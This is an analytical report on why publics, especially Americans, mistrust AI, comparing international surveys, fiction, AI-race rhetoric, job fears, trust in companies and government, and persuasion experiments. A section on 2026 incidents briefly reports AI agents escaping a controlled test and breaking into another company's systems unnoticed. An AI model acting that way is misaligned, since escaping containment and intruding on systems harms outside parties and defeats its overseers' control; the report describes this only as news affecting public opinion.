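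Neither this experiment nor Lundgren and Tallberg's tests whether race rhetoric lowers trust. A direct test would have to measure trust in AI companies separately from trust in the government, with separate results for Democrats and Republicans.

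## Why attitudes to AI differ between countries

Americans are three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly worried about AI. Neither fiction nor race rhetoric explains such differences well. Some of the countries where people are most worried play little part in the AI race, and people who watch the same Hollywood films hold very different views of AI. Comparing countries gives weaker evidence than an experiment, because countries differ in many ways at once, including wealth, politics and language, but it can show that an explanation doesn't fit the pattern of attitudes.

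### What the international surveys find

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares answers from 25 countries to Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and put the question to 5,023 Americans in June. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned.

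| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Main survey method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | Online |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% | Telephone |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | Telephone |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | Telephone |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | Telephone |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | Face to face |
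| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | Telephone |

Unlike Pew, the polling company Ipsos included China in its AI Monitor, which questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's HAI institute, people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half were nervous about them. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 62% of Britons said AI products made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026).

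The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest of these surveys, with 48,340 people in 47 countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of people regularly used AI on purpose, though about half did not feel they understood it. The survey also measured trust in AI at work by asking employees whether they relied on its output and were comfortable giving it information. Stanford HAI puts worldwide trust on this measure at 53%. Trust was between 40% and 48% in most of North America and Europe, and much higher in India and China, where more than 80% of employees said they regularly used AI at work.

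Trust in governments to regulate AI varies between countries even more than concern about AI does. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Indians' trust probably reflects faith in their country more than knowledge of its AI policy, because only 46% of them had heard or read anything about AI.

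### The same films, different opinions

People almost everywhere know Hollywood's hostile machines, but the share who are mainly concerned about AI ranges from 16% to 50% across countries. The Budapest students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed drew mainly on American films and named no Hungarian science fiction. Yet in the survey by Poushter and colleagues, 33% of Hungarians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 50% of Americans, which suggests that these films don't largely determine how much people worry.

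People in English-speaking countries, who watch Hollywood films in their own language, are among the most worried about AI, which does fit the fiction explanation. The United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom all rank in the top seven of the 25 countries for worry, and Ipsos places Britain in a group of "anxious anglophone countries". However, these countries also share news, social media and political arguments, any of which could spread worry about AI. People in Italy, Brazil and Greece, where English is not the main language, are also about as worried as Australians.

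Comparisons between countries also cannot detect an effect that is the same everywhere. If *The Terminator* had raised concern by ten percentage points in every country, the differences between countries would be the same as if nobody had made the film. The figures are therefore evidence against fiction as a reason why countries differ, but not against fiction having a similar effect in every country.

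Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points, the largest rise in the AI Monitor, according to Stanford HAI. Old films cannot easily explain this sudden change or the jump in American concern in 2023.

### Japan's friendly robots

A more specific version of the fiction explanation holds that Japanese readers find intelligent machines less threatening than Americans do because generations of them grew up with helpful robot characters. Japan's best-known fictional robots include Astro Boy, a robot child who protects people, and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a schoolboy.

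The 22-point gap in concern between Japan and the United States seems to support this, but the figures for Germany and South Korea fit it less well. The share of Germans who are mainly concerned, 29%, is almost the same as in Japan, although Germany has no comparable tradition of beloved robots. South Koreans are less concerned than Germans or the Japanese. Some of them also grew up with Japanese comics, but the comics are unlikely to have reassured them more than they reassured the Japanese.

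The share of people who are excited is a better test, because friendly robots should make people look forward to AI. Only 16% of Japanese adults are mainly excited, the same as in the median country and fewer than in Sweden (22%). Japan stands out for the 55% who are equally concerned and excited. They may have mixed feelings about AI, or they may prefer a middle answer on any subject.

Apart from its robot stories, Japan also differs from the United States in having a shrinking population, so people there may see a machine that does a person's job more as a replacement for a missing worker than as a rival. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in Japan expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs.

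A better test would compare Japanese people who read a lot of robot fiction with similar people who read little, although people's existing attitudes to AI could also affect how much of it they read. The claim also simplifies Japanese fiction. In *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), one of Japan's most famous animated films, a government program becomes self-aware and escapes its makers.

### Two rivals with opposite moods

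The United States and China are the main rivals in the race for AI dominance, but only the American public is clearly wary of AI. This suggests that race rhetoric does not generally make people mistrustful.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the newest comparison. It uses an online survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated statements about AI's benefits and risks to society from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The table gives average scores for seven of the countries.

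| Country | Benefits of AI | Risks of AI | Support for military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.56 | 5.39 |
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.12 | 5.30 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 5.28 | 5.15 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.30 | 4.88 |
| Finland | 4.11 | 5.07 | 4.79 |
| United Kingdom | 4.37 | 5.39 | 4.61 |

China is the only country in the table where people rated the benefits above the risks. Americans' scores were similar to those of the British and the Spanish, whose governments are not competing to lead the world in AI. Taking part in the race therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a country's public to be worried.

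Rhetoric about the AI race might still reassure people in China and alarm Americans, just as it might divide Republicans and Democrats. The survey makes this plausible, since Chinese respondents gave their own country 6.17 out of 7 for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans gave theirs 4.64. But if so, people's response to the race depends on how much they already trust their government, and that trust may also influence their views of AI directly.

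Trust in foreign regulators fits the race explanation better. Poushter and colleagues found that in the median country 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. People may think the United States and China are too hurried to regulate well. But trust in each of the three closely followed people's general opinion of it, so they may also just like the European Union more.

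### Who seems to be winning

Some people may mistrust AI because they think the wrong country is ahead. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), a POLITICO article from June 2026, describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Respondents in 11 countries, including Canada, France and the United Kingdom, saw China as the leader in AI. Those in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States saw America as the leader, but only 23% of Germans did.

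News reports disagree about how many people believe China leads in AI. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, a "clear majority" in each of the 11 countries put China ahead. But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives a figure of at least 40% for Canada, Britain and France. China was probably the most common answer in those three countries but not the majority answer.

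The American result is also hard to reconcile with another poll from the same month. In Public First's survey, 51% of Americans saw their own country as the leader, according to Futurism, but Pew Research Center found that only 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China. Another 51% of Pew's respondents said the countries were equal or that they were not sure, which can explain some of the gap. To close the gap completely, though, about three-quarters of this group would have to favour the United States when pressed, whereas those who did pick a country chose China by three to one. Differences in the samples or the wording probably matter too, since a country can dominate an industry without having the most advanced technology.

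Beliefs about which country is winning the AI race have no obvious relationship to concern about AI. Americans, Indians and the Japanese all tend to think the United States is ahead, yet concern is high in the United States and low in India and Japan. Germans are among the least likely to see the United States as the leader and are less worried than most Europeans. People around the world also seem to worry about AI itself. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of Public First's respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose geopolitical rivalries.

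Leading in AI does not make a country's models trusted either. According to The Next Web, people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones, while opinion on Chinese models was divided. Few people outside Japan are likely to have used a Japanese chatbot, so many were probably judging the country rather than its AI. Most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

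Changes in attitudes over time weaken the race explanation a little further. Dahlkamp reports that Americans aged 18 to 24 and young people in Britain both became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on society between 2025 and 2026. British politicians talk less than American ones about dominating the world in AI, so something the two countries share, such as worry about finding a first job, is a more likely explanation.

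### Fear of killer robots and of rivals

Jungherr and colleagues found almost no connection between believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions and overall support for the six military uses of AI. If killer-robot films shaped how people see military AI, people with this moral objection ought to oppose it in general. Support was much more closely related to whether people thought AI was good for society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 more points of support.

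The moral objection did matter for the one use that resembles a killer robot, a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. This was the least popular use in all nine countries, including China. Watching the same films could have produced this dislike, but so could a shared moral belief that a person should decide whether to kill. The survey had no questions about films, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

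People who saw greater risks in AI supported military AI slightly more, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful, assume that other countries are building it, and conclude that their own army needs it too. If so, race rhetoric could turn worry about AI into support for developing it. Alternatively, people who give high risk scores may simply think AI is important.

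Attitudes to rival countries mattered less than the race explanation suggests. Trust or distrust of China had no clear connection with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States. Distrust of Russia was associated with greater support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. Americans who trusted their own country more were also more supportive, but support was only about 0.4 points higher at the highest possible level of trust than at the lowest.

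The same study shows why national averages can mislead. Differences between countries made up only 4.8% of the total variance in support, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. The variance between countries was 0.079, so the variance within them was about 1.57. Taking square roots gives the typical distances:

√0.079 ≈ 0.28 points between a country's average and the overall average

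√1.57 ≈ 1.25 points between a person and the average of her own country

Chinese people are on average more favourable to military AI than Americans, but a randomly chosen American could easily be more favourable than a randomly chosen Chinese person. Nearly half of the variance between countries disappeared once the researchers allowed for people's views of AI, military force and world politics, and for their age, sex and education. Much of the difference between countries therefore comes from how many people hold each view, rather than from a distinct national way of thinking about military AI.

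### Growth, government and automation

Economic growth may explain some of the differences between countries that fiction and the race do not. Many adults in China and India have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived, so they have reason to expect the same of AI. Italians have seen little growth since 2000. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country conjoint experiment found no clear preference for safety over innovation in China or India, which is consistent with this explanation. Japan is an exception, because its economy has grown slowly for decades and its people are less worried than most.

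Expectations about jobs match concern more closely. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of people in India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected the reverse. Four of the five hopeful countries are among the six least concerned in the survey by Poushter and colleagues, and the United States and Canada are among the six most concerned. Both answers may come from a general pessimism about AI, so this pattern does not show that job fears cause the concern.

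Trust in government also goes with low concern about AI in several countries. In the same survey, trust was highest in India, Indonesia and Israel, where 19%, 32% and 21% of people were mainly concerned. In Greece, where trust was lowest, 47% were. People who trust officials may worry less because they expect them to prevent harm. But liking AI could also make people more trusting, because they see less need for regulation and are easier to satisfy. Trust also depends on who governs. In the United States, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI.

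Experience of automation may also explain some of the difference. South Korea, Japan and Germany use more industrial robots per factory worker than most countries, and their publics are less worried about AI than average. People there may have seen that factories can add robots without causing mass unemployment. But people in India are also relatively unworried, and the country has few robots, so experience cannot be the only explanation.

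These explanations overlap, and 25 countries are too few to separate them. A country with fast growth is also likely to have a more popular government and more hopeful workers.

### Why national figures may not be comparable

Part of the difference between countries may come from how pollsters reached people. Pew's partners interviewed people face to face in India and by telephone in Japan, but most respondents in the US and Australia filled in an online questionnaire. People often give more agreeable answers to an interviewer than they do online. This may partly explain why the two countries with online panels came joint first and third for concern. However, Italy's 50% came from telephone interviews, so high figures are not limited to online surveys.

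About a quarter of Indians did not answer the question about concern, which partly explains why only 19% of the whole sample were mainly concerned. Among those who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned (19 ÷ 74), which is still about half the American share.

Online surveys in poorer countries miss the many people who are offline. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne and KPMG study were disproportionately urban and highly educated. Such people are more likely to have office jobs in which AI is useful. The study found higher use of AI at work in several emerging economies than in rich ones, whereas data on whole populations show that AI use rises with national income. The differences between countries in the study remained after adjusting for age and education, but that adjustment cannot make up for the absence of people who never go online.

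Translation creates another difficulty. Jungherr and colleagues wrote their questions in German and had them translated. One statement was that military force is never justified, but the version for mainland China leaves out "never", which makes it easier to agree with. Respondents in Taiwan on average agreed both that military force is never justified and that Taiwan should use every means, including military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. Perhaps the translation was unclear, or perhaps many respondents tended to agree with whatever they read, which would also raise the Taiwanese scores for both the benefits and the risks of AI.

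The researchers tested whether their scale of support for military AI worked the same way in every country. If Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, and a bookkeeper in Taipei held the same opinion, but Ruth answered 4 and the other woman answered 5, comparing averages would show a difference in how people use the scale rather than in their opinions. The scale with all six uses failed this test, and separate scales for lethal and non-lethal uses only just passed, so small gaps between countries mean little. Relationships within a country, such as the link between seeing benefits in AI and supporting its military use, are safer to compare.

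People in China may also hide their views, because those who fear that officials could see their answers have a reason to praise a technology that the government promotes. Jungherr and colleagues found little sign that people avoided the questions. Only 6.6% of Chinese respondents said they could not assess any of the six military uses, compared with 28.5% in France, and outright refusals were rare everywhere. But nervous respondents could still have given the approved answer instead of leaving a blank.

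Fear of the authorities is probably not the main reason for Chinese optimism about AI, because people in Taiwan, a democracy with close cultural ties to China, rated AI's benefits almost as highly. The Taiwanese saw considerably more risk, which might mean that people in China were playing it down. But the gap was widest for losing control of one's life to AI (0.91 points) and narrowest for parties using AI to manipulate voters (0.26 points). If people in China were being cautious, the more political question should have produced the larger gap. However, that question may mean little in a one-party state, so the comparison leaves some doubt about how worried the Chinese public is.

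## How jobs, companies and events add to mistrust

Many Americans mistrust AI for reasons that have little to do with films or talk of a race. They expect it to eliminate jobs, and they doubt both the companies that build it and the government that should supervise them. No survey has measured all these causes in the same people, so nobody can say how much of the mistrust each one produces. But the evidence suggests that fiction and race rhetoric explain less of it than their prominence in the debate implies.

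### The timing test

Pew's measure of concern about AI jumped in 2023. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 is a likelier trigger than films about rebellious machines, which had been familiar for decades and so cannot by themselves have caused the rise.

Those who attribute the mistrust to fiction can reply that its old images matter more once the technology looks real. Someone who saw *The Terminator* in 1990 may have dismissed it as fantasy until a computer program answered her in fluent English. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who brought up *Terminator*, fits this account. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he also says he can "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

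If the reply is right, concern should have risen more after 2022 among people who know the films well than among similar people who don't. Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same people twice about science fiction and AI, but finished in 2020, too early to test this.

People's fears count somewhat against the reply. In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about 20 possible harms from AI. Job loss worried 64% of them, and more people were worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents and only three worried more than half, so between a quarter and a half must have been worried about rogue AI. The Decoder's summary, that real-world anxiety beat science fiction, is therefore a little too simple. The second most common fear, that people will become unable to think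 for themselves (56%), is also close to the plot of *WALL-E*, although Anthropic notes that smartphones had already raised that fear.

Race rhetoric began in 2017 and intensified in July 2025 with the White House's Action Plan, but Pew's figure jumped between those dates and hardly moved in the year after the plan. Gallup and Quinnipiac found more people expecting harm from AI in 2026 than in 2025. Race rhetoric could have contributed to that rise, but so could job fears, which grew over the same period.

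### Jobs

In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 65% expected national job losses. Fewer people fear for their own jobs, but that fear is growing. Quinnipiac University Poll found that it rose among employed people from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a higher figure, 41%, from a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. Its question was broader, covering reduced hours as well as lost jobs. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, might find it easier to imagine her firm cutting her to three days a week than dismissing her.

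Quinnipiac's poll suggests that workers do not judge AI only by the threat to their own jobs. Blue-collar workers were less likely than white-collar workers to be concerned about their own jobs (22% to 32%), but more likely to say that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (59% to 50%). The second gap is barely larger than chance could easily produce, because the poll included only 800 employed people.

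According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on employment, more than in any older group. But about a third of workers under 30 were worried about losing work to AI, compared with nearly half of workers aged 30 to 49. Many young people worry about finding a good job in the first place, which a question about losing one may not capture.

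Gallup's surveys only partly support the idea that job fears cause mistrust of AI. The share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs barely changed, from 75% before 2025 to 73% in 2025. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, so most of that fall must have had another cause. In 2026 both measures rose, especially among people under 30. In that group, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share seeing more harm than good rose by 11 points.

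Mistrust could also cause fears about jobs. Someone who thinks AI companies want to replace workers has a reason to expect job losses, whatever the products can do today.

### Companies

In a CBS News poll, 78% of Americans said that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers. The same share said the companies were doing so to give themselves more power, while 71% said it was for scientific and medical advances and 68% said it was to make tasks easier.

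Since 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% of respondents must have said that the companies want both power and scientific progress. They seem to see AI companies less as film villains than as something like a bank that overcharges for a useful service. All four figures may be somewhat too high, though, because the sample was opt-in and some people in such samples say yes to almost anything.

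In March, only 5% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said that the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% said they did not and 46% said they did not know enough to judge. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked the same question in April 2025, 37% said AI's leaders did not represent them and 54% did not know enough. Suspicion therefore seems to have grown mainly as people without an opinion formed one.

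Of people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% felt unrepresented, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This suspicion is therefore unlikely to come mainly from films, which should have the most influence on people who know little else about AI. Knowledgeable people may have read more about the companies, or people who already disliked the companies may have followed them more closely.

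Anthropic found that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Slightly more trusted state and local governments (19%), the federal government (20%) and international bodies (20%), and many more trusted independent experts (43%). Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells AI, and it follows them with its own policy proposals, such as mandatory safety tests. The polling firm YouGov collected the answers from an opt-in panel, but Anthropic decided how to present them. The 15% figure is unflattering to Anthropic, although it supports the case for the rules the company proposes. The figure is easier to believe because of Quinnipiac's result, which comes from a university with no AI products to sell.

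Gallup, which asks a milder question, found less severe mistrust. This year 27% of respondents trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. "Businesses" includes the local bank and supermarket as well as AI companies. Trust fell much more among people under 30, from 30% to 20%, in the same year that they became more worried about jobs.

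Talk of an AI race with China may have added to the mistrust of companies. People who hear executives cite China to oppose regulation could well conclude that the executives want power, but pollsters have not asked where the suspicion comes from. The nearest evidence is from Annenberg's spring survey, in which 5% of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on US competition with China, 43% expected a negative one and 30% were not sure. Some of those who expected a negative impact may have meant that America would fall behind, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous, but few people seem to find the race reassuring.

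### Government

Americans also doubt that their government will keep AI companies in check. In Annenberg's spring survey, 65% said it had done too little to regulate AI. Among those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said so, as did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive.

In May, 67% of respondents told CBS News that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately, including 80% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Some of this mistrust is therefore probably directed at the Trump administration and could shift under another president. CBS News (2026) also found that people who doubted the government were especially likely to expect job losses. This doesn't show that one belief causes the other, because liberals were more likely than conservatives to hold both.

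Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a similar partisan change in views of AI itself. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The overall share stayed at about 46%. The reversal is another sign that people judge AI partly by who is in power.

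People can want the government to act without trusting it. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, more than three times the share who trusted the federal government's decisions. Many would rather rely on the courts, and 47% chose legal liability for harm as one of the three best ways to make AI serve humanity.

Others may want institutions that monitor each other. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. People who considered monitoring AI more important were less likely to choose private firms.

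### How use and mistrust can rise together

Unfamiliarity is probably not the only reason people mistrust AI, since wider use has not reassured them. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Rutgers found that the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Over the same period, the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Daily users were almost as likely to be worried as everyone else (48% and 50%). The Rutgers samples were opt-in, but their results fit other polls in which use has grown and trust has not.

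One explanation for the mistrust is that many people who use AI did not choose to. Nearly a third of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires it. Others, like Ruth, worry about jobs because AI works well.

Mistrust among users can also increase without anyone changing her mind, because later users may be more reluctant than the first ones. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 100 use AI and 20% of them mistrust it, while 60% of the other 50 do. Then 22 of the non-users start using it because their employers insist, and 60% of those 22 go on mistrusting it. The share of users who mistrust AI is now

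(50 × 0.2 + 22 × 0.6) / 72 ≈ 32%

That is 12 points higher than before, although no one's opinion has changed. The town as a whole has not become more mistrustful either, so this effect cannot explain a rise in the national figures.

Frequent users have a better opinion of AI overall. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But the two groups were almost equally pessimistic about jobs (57% and 58%) and privacy (69% and 68%). Using AI may reassure people in general, but it does not seem to reassure them about these two dangers, which they mention most.

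The gap between heavy users and non-users was 12 points in the spring and twice that in the summer, while the total hardly changed. Experience with AI may have divided people more sharply. But some people moved from one group to the other, and users who gave up AI because they disliked it would widen the gap without changing their views.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging for AI companies. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never use it. Anthropic suggests this may be because users learn to do more with AI or discover its limits. It also says that the heaviest users may show where mainstream opinion is going, but concedes that early adopters probably had a different outlook to begin with. Quinnipiac's figures suggest the opposite, since white-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their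 jobs (49% to 18%) and more afraid of losing those jobs.

### Incidents and warnings in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed an incident that resembled a film plot: its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. The heads of leading companies called for a slower pace. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News.

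In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown.

Few pollsters have asked the same question before and after the news, which is necessary to measure its effect. Only the first two comparisons in the table use the same wording. In March, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while in September Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's September poll recorded hardly any unsure answers, unlike Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

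| Opinion | Earlier in 2026 | September 2026 | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (Reuters/Ipsos, August) | 39% (Reuters/Ipsos) | Yes |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac) | Yes |
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (Pew, February) | 64% (AP-NORC) | No |
| Concern about human survival | 41% (YouGov, March) | 73% (Quinnipiac) | No |

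The result in the last row looks dramatic partly because of the wording. More people worry about an event that "could" happen than about one that "will", and naming AI probably affects the result too.

In September, Reuters/Ipsos found the highest share of negative answers since it began asking in March, three points more than in August. That rise could be due to chance, because if the two samples were about the same size, the margin of error for the change is about 3.8 points, and more after weighting. The August poll also came after the break-in, so the comparison can only show the effect of later news, such as the resignation and the companies' warnings. Quinnipiac's polls cover the whole summer and show a two-point fall, which is also well within the margin of error.

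The polls therefore do not show a clear shift. Even a clear shift would be hard to attribute to the incidents, because data centres had become an issue in an election campaign at the time. But these polls would probably have shown a jump of ten points, so the news does not seem to have greatly changed public opinion of AI within a few weeks.

Opinions about AI can change noticeably in a few months. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. When Quinnipiac gave opponents a list of possible reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Higher bills seem to have influenced people more than any warning about human survival, although Quinnipiac's list did not include dislike of AI itself.

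The incidents also did not make rebellious machines people's greatest fear. In mid-September, CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use them to do harm. In October, hacking was the danger that most people in the ABC News poll considered a high risk. That concern fits the summer's news, but without an earlier poll nobody can tell whether it was new.

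Annenberg is in the best position to find out more, because 1,241 people answered both of its surveys. The second ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI says it traced the break-in to its agents. Annenberg could survey the same people again to see whose opinions changed afterwards. It could also compare those who followed the news with those who didn't, although these groups would differ in other ways.

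### Whether the mistrust is warranted

There is some evidence that the public misjudges the technology. The Rutgers researchers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about the same as guessing between two answers. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. In the October ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally but only 42% said it was good for society, which may be another sign of misjudgment.

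Jacovi, Miller and colleagues propose that mistrust is unwarranted if it would stay the same however well the system worked. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 14% still wanted to rely only on the human, which looks like unwarranted mistrust. The 81% who wanted both are easier to defend, because someone can accept that a program is more accurate on average and still want a doctor to catch its occasional strange mistakes.

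Fears about jobs are harder to judge because most of the poll questions are about the next ten or twenty years. Employment figures up to early 2026 showed little sign of mass layoffs caused by AI, but it is too early to know whether the pessimists are wrong.

The case that the public judges institutions correctly is stronger, because judging them takes no technical knowledge. In March, 76% of respondents told Quinnipiac that businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. A few months later, a leading company discovered that it had not known what its own agents were doing. In September, 73% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that they worried AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. By then, the heads of some of those companies were asking for more oversight.

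But the incidents cannot have caused most of this mistrust, because it predates them. More than six months before the break-in, Anthropic found that only 15% trusted AI companies. That mistrust was warranted only if it came from the companies' earlier conduct, such as their secrecy or their resistance to regulation. Some people may have formed their view that way, while others may mistrust every large company and have been right about this one by luck. The public also learned of the break-in partly because OpenAI disclosed it. People whose mistrust responds to evidence should give the company some credit for that, while holding the lapse against it.

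## Whether messages change views of AI risk

Reading a single article can change the views people express about AI a few minutes later. Warnings often have a larger effect than praise, and a text's claims matter more than its style. But support for regulation changes only a little, and hardly any studies have checked whether the effects last.

### Articles about benefits and risks

In May 2024 US researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Some also read one of two mock news articles, each about 400 words long. "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All" promised more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work and lessons tailored to each pupil. The other article covered the same subjects but described what could go wrong, such as students no longer learning to write. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

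Compared with people who saw only the definition, readers of the favourable article rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life 0.40 points higher, and readers of the unfavourable article rated it 0.80 points lower. The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one did not reduce it. The researchers report that support for developing AI rose by 0.24 points after the favourable article and fell by 0.67 after the unfavourable one, but they give the same figures for a different question, so one pair may be a copying error.

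The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read, so its hasty members stayed in. This may be why that group had 1,330 members and the others only 829 and 877. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids this problem, because the same rule applied to both. They differed by 1.2 points on the question about AI's effects.

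Shorter messages have changed views less. In a 2020 experiment reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some of the 1,936 respondents read one sentence saying that AI can improve lives and solve many problems. Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 among those who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the fearful one and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and fearful groups was statistically significant. Adding a matching picture to each sentence widened that gap from 0.18 points to 0.48.

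The largest effects come from an experiment on a narrower subject, AI's environmental impact. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a discussion paper from the Bonn economics institute IZA, reports on 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. Some read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. A comparison group read nothing.

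On a scale from −100 to 100, the comparison group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5. The favourable text raised the rating by 20.5 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4. When asked what view the text expressed, readers placed the favourable one above 70 and the unfavourable one below −70, so their own opinions moved at most a little over a third of the way towards the text.

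The unfavourable text also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although it was only about electricity. The favourable text had no clear effect on those ratings. This may reflect negativity bias, the tendency of bad news to affect people more than good news, which *The guarded engagement loop* describes as well established. But the favourable text had the larger effect on support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, raising it by 15.4 points, while the unfavourable text lowered it by 6.3. The favourable text was about energy use in buildings, so its match with the question probably mattered more than its tone.

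### Extinction and everyday harms

Some critics accept that warnings about existential risk (human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) affect the public, and object to them for that reason. They argue that such warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about catastrophe, another saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a comparison group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only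 their content differed.

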